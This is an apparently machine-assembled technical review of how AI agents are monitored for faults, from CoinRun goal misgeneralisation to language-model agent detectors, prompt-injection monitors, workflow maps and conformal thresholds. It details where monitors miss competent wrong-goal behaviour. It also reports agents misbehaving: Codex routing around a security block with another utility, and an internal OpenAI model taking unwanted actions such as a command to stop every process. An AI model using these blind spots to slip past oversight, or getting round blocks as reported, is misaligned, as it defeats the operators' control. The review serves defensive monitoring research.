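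An agent that behaves this way could be trying to run right or to reach the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. The value function trained alongside the policy, however, gave its highest values next to the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. A monitor that tracked these values would record a rise as the agent approached the wall, just as in a successful training run.

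### What the recorded runs can't settle

Let $\pi_{\text{coin}}$ be a policy that goes to the coin and $\pi_{\text{right}}$ a policy that runs right, and suppose that they choose the same actions in every training level. Any record $D$ of training runs is then equally probable under both policies, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\pi_{\text{coin}} \mid D)}{P(\pi_{\text{right}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \pi_{\text{coin}})}{P(D \mid \pi_{\text{right}})} \cdot \frac{P(\pi_{\text{coin}})}{P(\pi_{\text{right}})} = \frac{P(\pi_{\text{coin}})}{P(\pi_{\text{right}})}$$

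However many runs the operator records, the odds don't move.

Comparing the deployed agent with a copy from before deployment doesn't help either. The policy hasn't changed, so the KL divergence between the two is zero in every state, even next to a misplaced coin. The action term in a run's probability is normal, so any signal has to come from the start term or the world term, which also react to harmless new levels.

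Most other detectors have little evidence that anything is wrong. A jump over a coin moves the agent as far as any other jump, so a forward model of its movements will predict the jump well. A reference policy trained in the same levels would probably run right too. The members of an ensemble would probably do the same, unless their training made them disagree about the goal, as a method called ACE attempts in CoinRun.

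A detector of unfamiliar states might react to the coin's unusual position. But it would raise the same alarm for an agent about to collect the coin, since both agents face the same screen. The agent that collects the coin may even look more anomalous afterwards, because its run ends halfway through the level, which no successful baseline run did. The faulty agent keeps moving right as usual, and its run looks strange only when it continues after reaching the wall, where successful training runs ended.

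One could instead check whether the agent still behaves as if it had a goal. Langosco and colleagues do this by comparing two explanations of a run $\tau$. Under the "agent" explanation, the run heads for some goal, and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ averages the run's probability over all possible goals. Under the "device" explanation, the run follows a fixed rule that maps what lies ahead to an action, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ averages over all such rules. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, then

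$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

They computed this for four kinds of run that they constructed in a gridworld:

| Run | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $P(\text{agent} \mid \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, run reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, run reaches the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
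| Goal moved, run goes to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, run mostly wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The measure identifies runs in which the agent has lost its competence, but it gives the same score whether the agent competently pursues the right goal or the wrong one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish those two cases by the agent's reward, which a deployed monitor often can't compute.

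The same calculation can estimate which goal best fits a run, and an operator could compare the estimate with the intended goal. This is feasible when every possible goal is a square on a small grid. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

The failures that are hardest to detect can also do the most damage. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. In training, it often had a partner bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which most detectors would notice. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot smoothly around the obstacles and did far worse than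 an agent acting at random. Its observations included the penalties it was receiving, so a monitor that read them could have caught the problem. The same monitor would miss the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin, because that agent receives no penalty.

### The variety that matters

The agent trained on a hundred thousand different levels but didn't learn to go to the coin, because the coin's position was the same in all of them. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

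In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even after they had moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sometimes training lacks variety because the runs are too short. One of Shah and colleagues' agents collects apples in a gridworld with monsters and can pick up shields for protection. It trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, so shields were useful. In runs of 200 steps, agents often destroyed all the monsters and so created an unfamiliar situation themselves. This agent then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on runs of 100 steps solved the problem.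 A detector with a baseline of 25-step runs would have treated shield-collecting as normal.

Varied training can prepare an agent for situations that are missing from the detector's baseline. Suppose an operator trains an agent on levels where the coin is misplaced 2% of the time, so that it learns the right goal, and then records thirty runs as a baseline. The chance that the baseline includes a misplaced coin is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If it includes none, the detector may raise its first alarm when the agent correctly stops for a coin in the middle of a level.

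Detectors are most needed for features that nobody thought to vary in training. An operator who knows that the coin's position matters can vary it and hardly needs a detector for that fault. Shah and colleagues note that training always holds many features fixed and that it is very difficult to anticipate all the relevant ones before deployment. They recommend monitoring deployed models partly for this reason. They also note that many of their examples were designed to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralisation is.

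### Asking an expert for help

An agent could also try to recognise unfamiliar situations and hand control to someone better informed. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with coins in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the expert chose the action if a detector triggered a request for help.

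Five of the detectors measured how uncertain the agent was about what to do. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent sampled. Two more used the raw network outputs (logits) behind those probabilities. The fifth used the entropy of the whole action distribution. The thresholds were percentiles of the same measures in ordinary levels.

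All five improved the agent's score, even when it rarely asked for help, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent becomes uncertain when it finds no coin at the wall and the level doesn't end. It would also have had little practice at choosing actions there, because its successful training runs ended when it reached the wall.

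The request rates also suggest that the scores barely distinguish steps in ordinary levels from steps in levels with misplaced coins, which would mean an AUROC of about 0.5. By construction, a threshold at the 20th percentile flags 20% of steps in ordinary levels. It also flagged close to 20% in levels with misplaced coins, and the match held at other percentiles, so the scores seem to be distributed alike in both. This inference is rough because the expert's interventions affected which states the agent reached, but it suggests that uncertainty moved towards the end of the level without becoming more common overall.

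Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, the detector that scores an input by its distance from a learned centre. One version used the raw image and barely outperformed the uncertainty measures, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. Another used the agent's own features, taken from its second-to-last layer, and did clearly better. However, they found no correlation between this version's requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

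At the same rate of requests, asking at random with a fixed probability at each step did significantly better than the uncertainty measures and about as well as Deep SVDD.

The likely reason is the timing of the requests. Suppose that three steps near the coin decide whether the agent collects it, and that the expert's action at any one of them is enough to collect it. Asking on a random 20% of steps then succeeds in 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of levels without detecting anything, while a detector that makes all its requests at the wall succeeds in none. The version of Deep SVDD that used the agent's features also spread its requests over the whole level, so the same effect may explain its good result.

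### Does the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much room for improvement there was, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper networks in the levels with misplaced coins. At each step, the helper chose between the agent's action and the expert's. Neither helper would be available in a real deployment, because each had learned from the levels in which it was tested. Both did far better than every detector, and even better than the expert acting alone.

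The helper that received raw images asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on 0% when it was absent. The other helper, which received the agent's features, asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be, whether or not a coin was there.

Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. This is plausible because the coin was always next to the wall in training, so the agent could do well without representing it. It also fits the earlier finding that the coin made no difference to the value function. If they are right, no detector that relies only on these features or on the action probabilities can react to a misplaced coin. Müller and colleagues' car, which ignores signs of a forest fire, has the same limitation, and they also proposed a separate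 detector.

The evidence is indirect, though. The second helper may have had information about the coin but relied on ledges because they were an easier guide to where help was needed, a shortcut much like the agent's own. Training a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is visible would be a more direct test. Even if the second-to-last layer doesn't retain information about the coin, earlier layers might. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it, which would be hard to explain if its network had discarded that information completely.

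The results of the helper with raw images show that the images contained enough information to ask at the right moments, but not that a detector could have found the coin without guidance. This helper learned from rewards in the changed levels which of the many details on the screen mattered, while Deep SVDD had no such information.

### Nineteen environments

The same four researchers later compared many more methods. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control"), a benchmark in which a "novice" agent must decide at each step whether to act or let an expert act. The novice has mastered its training tasks but has never worked with the expert. A later version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), calls this setting YRC-0.

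The first version covers 19 environments: 11 Procgen games, 3 MiniGrid tasks and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each request for help has a price of

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\bar G}{\bar L}$$

where $\bar G$ is the expert's average score per run, $\bar L$ is its average number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a number from 0 to 1. For example, if the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each request costs 0.1 points. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert yields about zero. Each method's final score summarises its results over several values of $\alpha$.

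Thresholds are hard to set in this setting because the new environment and the expert aren't available beforehand. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation in the training environment, where the novice stands in for the expert and a less trained copy stands in for the novice. They then choose the threshold that works best for this pair. Using the real test conditions to choose the threshold instead made little difference in most environments, so badly set thresholds don't seem to be the main difficulty.

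None of the 23 methods was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, outperformed more sophisticated methods in several environments. Scores based on the novice's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments. Helpers trained on the test tasks did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 environments. These helpers did better with raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities in 15 environments. This last result agrees with the CoinRun study and extends it to other tasks.

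The win for confidence scores in YRC-Bench doesn't overturn the CoinRun study, where Deep SVDD on the agent's features came out ahead, because the two studies test different kinds of failure. In YRC-Bench, the Procgen games change from easy levels to hard ones, and the coin in CoinRun isn't deliberately moved to a place that exposes a wrong goal. A novice in a harder level may well be unsure what to do, so low confidence can be a useful warning. In LavaGap, a MiniGrid task in which stepping into lava is fatal, one of the confidence scores came close to the trained helpers. But an agent that runs confidently past a coin doesn't give this warning, so YRC-Bench is mostly evidence about agents that lack competence.

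The comparison may also be unfair to Deep SVDD. Danesh and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings. They also write in the appendix that the expert takes over when the anomaly score is below the threshold, the reverse of the rule in the main text. This may be only a writing error, but if the program worked that way, the expert took over in the most familiar situations.

Both studies measure how much help improves the score rather than how well a detector recognises a fault. A well-timed request can raise the score even if nothing is wrong, while a correct alarm at the wall adds almost nothing to it if the coin is far behind. For example, the better CoinRun helper would miss almost nine in ten steps with a coin present if it were judged as a coin detector, but it doesn't need to ask for help at all of them. The experts were also programs that could take over for a single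 step and then hand back control. A human expert would need time to understand the situation, which would make scattered random requests much less useful.

A direct test of detection would compare an agent that collects misplaced coins with one that runs past them on the same levels. It would measure whether a detector's scores separate the two agents, and whether they do so before the second agent reaches the wall. Neither study made this comparison.

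## Does the problem carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by writing text. Some of that text calls *tools*, which are programs such as an email client, a database or a web browser. The agent's state is everything it has read and written so far, and its action is the next message or tool call. A trajectory is a series of these messages and calls, together with whatever the tools return. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that normally reads a ticket, writes a summary and sends an email.

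The three terms of a run's probability carry over to language-model agents. The start term covers the user's request, the action term covers the agent's choices, and the world term covers the tools' outputs and the user's replies. Each request therefore acts as a new level. If a customer writes about a problem that no earlier ticket mentioned, the start term falls even if the agent handles the ticket well, and the world term falls too once the agent looks up unfamiliar records. No fixed generator produces these requests. Customers raise new kinds of problem and companies add new tools, so a customer-service agent is often closer to the open-ended case than to the maze.

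Even one request has no single normal trajectory. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions and found between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs. Accuracy was lower when the sequences varied more, at 82–87% on questions with at most two different sequences and 41–65% on questions with four or more. Using this variation to detect errors resembles ensemble disagreement, but compares repeated runs of one policy instead of several policies. It has the same weakness, because an agent that misreads a request the same way every time looks consistent. An operator also can't repeat actions with real effects, such as sending an email, just to measure variation.

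### Which baselines still make sense

A previous version of the model can serve as a reference policy. This works well for checking an update, as in the earlier tests for shifts in a model's outputs. It works less well for live monitoring, because two well-behaved models may word the same reply differently, and a comparison of word probabilities counts that difference as a deviation.

Logs of past runs depend heavily on the type of request. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that served simulated airline and retail customers. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, so length alone was a useful predictor of failure, with an AUROC of 0.740. Failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so the same score did slightly worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.456.

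Unlike the maze agent, a language-model agent starts each run with a written request from the user, so a detector can compare the agent's actions with that request instead of with earlier runs. In principle, this could catch an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, provided the detector can interpret the request correctly and the request is specific enough to rule out that goal.

### Matching the steps to the request

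In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) built a small detector that uses the request. The data were lists of steps from two public collections, written as short commands ("Check roaming charges") or tool calls. To make anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three steps that didn't belong, such as searching for new apps while changing a phone contract.

Advani's first attempt did not use the request. It turned each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the step's meaning, and averaged the embeddings over the run. Standard detectors then looked for outliers among the averages. The best F1 score was 0.69, from a type of autoencoder, and an isolation forest scored 0.53. Both scores are poor, because about 46% of the test runs were anomalous and a detector that flagged every run would have scored 0.63. Averaging dilutes a strange step, as it did with the mean Hellinger distance.

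Advani next trained the embeddings so that each request lay close to its own steps and far from the steps for other requests. This raised F1 to about 0.82, but training on one data format hurt performance on the other, and the method still ignored the order of the steps.

The final version, Trajectory Guard, adds a recurrent network that reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Training minimises the sum of a matching error and a reconstruction error:

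$$\mathcal L = \max\big(0,\; d(q, v^+) - d(q, v^-) + 1\big) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x)$$

Here $q$ is the vector for the request, $v^+$ the vector for the steps that belong to it, $v^-$ the vector for the steps of another request, and $d$ the distance between two of these vectors. $\mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat x)$ is the average squared difference between the step embeddings $x$ and their reconstruction $\hat x$. The matching error is zero only if the right steps are closer to the request than the wrong ones by at least 1. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with the matching error alone, 0.75 with the reconstruction error alone, and 0.92 with both.

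On the test data, Trajectory Guard had an F1 of 0.88 for the commands and 0.94 for the tool calls. It took 32 milliseconds to check a run on a graphics processor, while hosted language models took 557 to 735 milliseconds to judge the same runs. The best of the hosted models had a slightly higher F1 on the combined data (0.95, compared with 0.92 for Trajectory Guard).

The published precision and recall imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 4% of the good tool-call runs and nearly 10% of the good command runs. If faults were as rare as in the earlier base-rate example, almost all of its alarms would be false. Advani also tested it on two outside collections of real failures and security problems, where it caught 92% and 86% of the anomalies. Neither collection contains normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%, and the false alarm rate on these unfamiliar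 runs is unknown.

F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. Advani attributes this to representing every run with 128 numbers, which can't hold a long run in full, so even a valid long run is reconstructed badly. An unusually long but legitimate request would therefore tend to raise the anomaly score.

### Anomalies made from correct runs

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced anomalies on a larger scale. They started from correct runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks. They then corrupted one step in each run and had a language model write a continuation consistent with the error. Some of the corrupted runs contain a reasoning mistake or a wrong tool call, and others contain a pointless loop. In the rest, the agent carries on although the task is finished or has become impossible.

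This method yields exact labels with little effort, because Liu and colleagues know which step they changed. Reviewers who checked 500 runs agreed with the labelled type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous. The detector, TrajAD, is a language model with four billion parameters, fine-tuned on these runs. Its F1 score, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. TrajAD identified the faulty step in 53.75% of cases, while none of the models without fine-tuning reached 10%.

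Altered runs are good for measuring sensitivity. The normal and faulty versions use the same task, so the result can't be due to a difference in difficulty, and researchers can test one kind of error at a time. But altered runs don't show how often real agents make these errors, and they include only errors that somebody thought to insert.

The normal half is also cleaner than real work. Liu and colleagues discarded about 8% of the original runs because a validator model flagged their reasoning as incoherent. They also define a run as inefficient if a shorter one would have achieved the same result. An agent in an unfamiliar code base has to open files that turn out to be irrelevant, so this definition counts sensible exploration as an anomaly.

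A detector may even learn to recognise the writing style of the model that continued the faulty runs instead of the faults. When Liu and colleagues trained TrajAD without the household tasks and then tested it on them, its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as when training included those tasks (83.8%). TrajAD could have learned what errors look like in general, but learning the style of the continuations would also explain the result, because the same procedure created the anomalies in every domain. Its score for locating the error fell further, from 52.5% to 38.3%.

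Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give a reason to think the problem may carry over to language-model agents. They trained several detectors to spot agents following instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. They trained the detectors on one synthetic benchmark, AgentDrift, and tested them on recorded runs from another, AgentDojo. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, even for a type of detector that reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. In each benchmark, surface features such as the generator's templates or fixed attack phrases separated attacks from normal runs. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites another failure, by an earlier classifier that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data.

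One monitor, AlignmentCheck, did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and the model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. It probably helps that AlignmentCheck has no record of past runs that could become outdated. Most of its alarms would still be false in ordinary use. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that if 2% of runs were attacks, fewer than one in ten alarms from a version built on an open model would be real. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of test runs, which makes precision look far better than it would be in deployment.

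### Failures that nobody inserted

The customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied contain the agent's own mistakes. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped early and handed the customer to a human, often with a polite and fluent message. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained an action that made the goal unreachable. Omissions are hard for a behavioural detector to catch because the agent may not do anything strange.

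Their detector learns only from successful runs. It reads the model's internal activations $h_t$ just before each action and measures how far they lie from the average $\mu$ of the successful runs:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the usual spread of each activation and $d$ is the number of activations. The score of a run is its largest $z_t$, so ordinary steps can't dilute a strange one. This score had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.551 for a score based on the text of the conversation. Part of this advantage comes from length, since a long run has more chances to produce a high maximum. After Naagarajan and Streif adjusted for length, the AUROCs were 0.679 and 0.543. Among failures without any tool error, the AUROC of the activation score was only 0.624.

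The text-based score also depended on which model played the customer. Its AUROC was 0.805 with GPT-4o but fell to 0.547 when Naagarajan and Streif used an open model instead, while the activation score's AUROC changed only from 0.781 to 0.810. The customer writes half of the transcript, so a change in how customers write can make a text detector fail without any change in the agent. The activation score avoids this problem here, but it requires access to the network's activations.

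### Fixed workflows

Comparison with past runs works best when an agent repeats a small number of procedures. Dang's system, Praetor, blocks any tool call that doesn't fit a map of verified normal runs. To build the map, it records a few hundred attack-free runs. Each state in the map consists of a tool and up to three tools called before it, and an arrow leads from one state to another if the second followed the first in the records. Praetor removes states with fewer than three recorded continuations because they are too rare for reliable limits.

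Each arrow also has limits on the values passed to the tool. A number must lie within the recorded range, widened by 5%. A text's embedding must be close enough to the average embedding of the recorded texts. Sensitive values such as file paths must exactly match a recorded value. During a live run, Praetor looks up the proposed call in the map and blocks it if no arrow matches or a value breaks a limit.

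In Dang's example, an attacker plants text that makes the customer-service agent skip the summary and email the ticket to an outside address. In the recorded runs, the agent never sent an email directly after reading a ticket, so Praetor blocks the call. A customer who asks for a copy of the ticket without a summary would trigger the same block.

Praetor reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 79.0% without protection to 2.2%, averaged over three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system tasks and database administration). The share was higher for two more open-ended agents, a travel planner (8.6%) and a research assistant (12.6%). Praetor also caused 2 of 100 normal customer-service tasks to fail. The normal runs and the attacks came from different benchmarks, which made some attacks easy to recognise. In customer service, 42% of the attempts at multi-step data theft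 ended with a tool that the recorded runs had never used.

The number of possible states helps explain why fixed workflows are easier. The customer-service agent has 15 tools, so with a window of three earlier calls there are at most 15⁴, or about 50,000, combinations. It used so few of them that its map has only 450 states, with fewer than two permitted next tools on average. The research assistant has 64 tools and up to 64⁴, or about 17 million, combinations, but Dang recorded only 500 runs of each agent, so many legitimate sequences are probably missing from the research assistant's map. Dang expects more normal tasks to fail under Praetor when the work is open-ended, but doesn't report how many did.

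Even a fixed workflow changes. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24% of normal tasks failed. Adding 350 human-approved sequences reduced this to 3.8% and took an estimated 8.75 hours of work. Praetor can also miss a fault that stays within the map. For example, an agent that reads the right ticket, writes a misleading summary and emails it to the usual address might pass every check.

New tools can even reverse the ranking of detectors. Abbasi and colleagues measured the share of tool calls in a test that used tools seen in training. When this share fell below about 50%, the detectors that had done better in the standard test did worse than the others. One cause was the input that stood for "unknown tool". This input never occurred in training, so the network's output for it was arbitrary, just as a reference policy's output is arbitrary in a flooded maze. Replacing some known tools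 with "unknown" during training largely removed the reversal.

Describing the actions differently could also make a map less sensitive to new content. The system in *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's prompt or an untrusted web page. An email address may be new in every run, but if it always comes from the user, its recorded source stays the same.

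### Coding agents on ordinary computers

Coding agents are at the opposite extreme from a fixed workflow. They install software, run commands and try something else when a command fails. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, reports one week of data from June 2026 on such agents running on computers protected by the company's behavioural rules. Most of those rules predate coding agents.

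Agents triggered many rules written for human attackers. Counted by affected machines, 56.2% of the alerts that blocked an action concerned access to stored credentials, and 28.8% concerned the execution of suspicious commands. In one case, a browser-automation skill used by Claude Code decrypted browser data, which password thieves also do. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly benign but thinks the alert was justified. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows utility popular with attackers. After Sophos' software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to a second utility that attackers also favour.

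This switching used to be good evidence of a human intruder, because a simple malicious script would have given up. Harmless agents now do it routinely. These rules are based on the behaviour of ordinary users and known attackers, and a coding agent doing its job resembles the attackers in some respects.

Whether these alerts count as false alarms depends on what the rules are for. They are false alarms if the aim is to find intruders, but an operator may still want to stop an agent from reading passwords or adding programs that run at startup. Sophos has adjusted one old rule to reduce false alarms from agents and argues that others should stay as they are. It describes the data as a first pass. The published percentages are shares of alerts, not of agent sessions, so they don't give a false alarm rate.

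### What deployed monitors claim to do

Commercial monitoring combines several of these approaches. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that first uses statistical tests and small models to pick out unusual sessions. A second stage analyses the flagged sessions, reaches a verdict and explains it, and a third examines individual tool calls. The service looks for misuse of tools, abuse of privileges, endless loops, excessive use of resources and agents that abandon their assigned role. It analyses logs outside the live run, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but a harmful action may be over before the alarm is raised. Passing on only the unusual sessions saves money, but a competent agent with the wrong goal could escape the more careful analysis by looking statistically normal.

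AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* is guidance for companies that build their own monitoring. It recommends a separate baseline for each agent, because generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed detections. The operator might track the number of outgoing emails for a customer-service agent and the commands run by a coding agent. AWS recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, although these can miss slow drift. If an anomaly is severe enough, an automatic process saves the agent's state and revokes its credentials, so a false alarm would interrupt real work as well as waste an analyst's time.

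Neither document gives a false alarm rate or a detection rate, so customers would have to measure on their own traffic how often a properly working agent triggers an alarm on an unfamiliar request.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for an internal model that works on one problem for hours or days. OpenAI had paused access to the model after it took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had not revealed. The new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it develops, because a sequence of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. It looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Like AlignmentCheck, it compares the agent's behaviour with a stated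 limit on what the agent should do rather than with a statistical record of earlier runs.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low-severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran. The replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, and they cover only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since tuned them to interrupt less often, but has not published how many interruptions were unnecessary.

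## What reduces false alarms without hiding real faults?

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also hides some real faults. To do better, the operator has to give the detector information that helps distinguish harmless novelty from faults, or make false alarms less burdensome.

### Judging actions in their context

A detector can score how unusual an action is for the agent's situation and ignore how unusual the situation is. In the earlier drift-score example, the wall-follower's average score rose from 1 to 1.75 only because the new maze had more openings. With separate baselines for openings and corridors, the score would be 0 in both mazes, because the agent's probabilities at an opening never change.

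There is little direct evidence on how much this helps. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced ACTI, including the action raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, as did using a separate normal value for each step. Including the action can help because a model without it has to allow for everything the policy might do, so an abnormal result of one action can pass for a normal result of another. The paper suggests that the gain was small because the tested policies nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the state already revealed the action. The gain might be larger for more random policies. All six environments were fixed tasks, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms conditioning would prevent in new levels.

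Separate baselines also need more data. For each policy, the study used 30 clean runs to fit the detectors, 20 to estimate the normal value at each step and 20 to set the threshold. An operator with ten contexts might need that many runs in each.

Conditioning hides some faults. Suppose the wall-follower comes to a free-standing pillar on its left. It turns left at every corner and circles the pillar forever. The baseline predicts each turn, so the score stays at 0. A second score based on where the agent spends its time could catch this, but it would also bring back the alarms about unfamiliar places.

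The context used to choose a baseline should be something the agent can't change. If the operator kept a separate baseline for stationary cars, a car parked on an on-ramp would look normal. Weather or road type would be a safer choice.

When an agent first enters a flooded corridor, the detector has no baseline for flooded corridors. It can use the baseline for dry corridors, which assumes that a fault-free agent behaves the same way in both, or it can report that it has no baseline. In an open-ended world, new conditions would keep appearing, so the operator would keep receiving such reports.

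### Calibrating on whole levels

Even with good conditioning, scores will differ between levels, and the threshold has to allow for this. Conformal prediction can do so if the operator holds out whole levels instead of single steps. Each held-out level $i$ gets one score $A_i$, such as the highest score of any step in its run. The detector then ranks the new level's score among them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : A_i \ge A_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

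*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula for outliers of any kind, but with lower scores for more unusual data. If the new level comes from the same source as the $n$ held-out ones and the agent has no fault, every rank is equally likely. An alarm set at $p \le 0.01$ then goes off in at most 1% of normal runs.

With $n$ held-out mazes, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector set to 1% can raise an alarm only if $n$ is at least 99. With thirty mazes, it would never raise one.

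Recording more steps in each level doesn't reduce the number of levels needed. In *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) extended conformal prediction to data that come in groups (here, levels). As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, the method gives each of $K$ groups a total weight of $1/(K+1)$, divided equally among its observations. The remaining $1/(K+1)$ goes to an infinite score that stands in for the new group. A 1% threshold is finite only if that weight is at most 1%, which again requires at least 99 levels. For an agent, this version limits only the average share of steps flagged, so the false alarms could all fall in a few levels.

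Mallick and colleagues also use the first few observations from the new group to adjust what counts as normal there. This could reduce false alarms in an unusual maze, but a fault present from the first step would also affect the adjustment. Their guarantee assumes that observations within a group are independent, but consecutive steps of a run are not independent.

The 1%, like the earlier 3% for thirty levels, is only an average over possible calibration sets. With exactly 99 levels, the true false alarm rate has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 14% chance of being above 2%. An operator who sets the threshold at the highest held-out score needs 299 levels to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 1%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of assurance for all thresholds at once, though the adjustment sometimes reduces the number of outliers detected.

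If faults are rare, the operator may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of $m$ runs, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ runs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected value of that share at or below $q$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration data. However, flagging a single faulty run among 1,000 with $q$ = 10% requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, and so at least 9,999 held-out levels.

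Pooling weak evidence from many runs, for instance to check whether an update has changed the agent, requires more care. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that a test designed for a 5% false positive rate would have a rate of 20.5% with large samples and three times as many test runs as calibration runs.

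### A guarantee for single transitions

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to transitions. They train five networks to compress and reconstruct the next state, with the current state as an extra input. They then set a threshold so that a share $\delta$ of the networks' reconstruction errors on normal steps in the training environment fall below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors on a new step are at or above the threshold.

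According to the paper, this guarantees a true positive rate of $1-\delta$, meaning that the detector catches at least that share of out-of-distribution steps. The calibration data can't establish this because they contain no such steps, but they do limit false alarms. On average, a network's error is below the threshold on a share $\delta$ of normal steps, so the detector flags at most about $1-\delta$ of them. With $\delta = 0.95$, the false alarm rate is up to 5% per step, provided that the new steps resemble the calibration steps.

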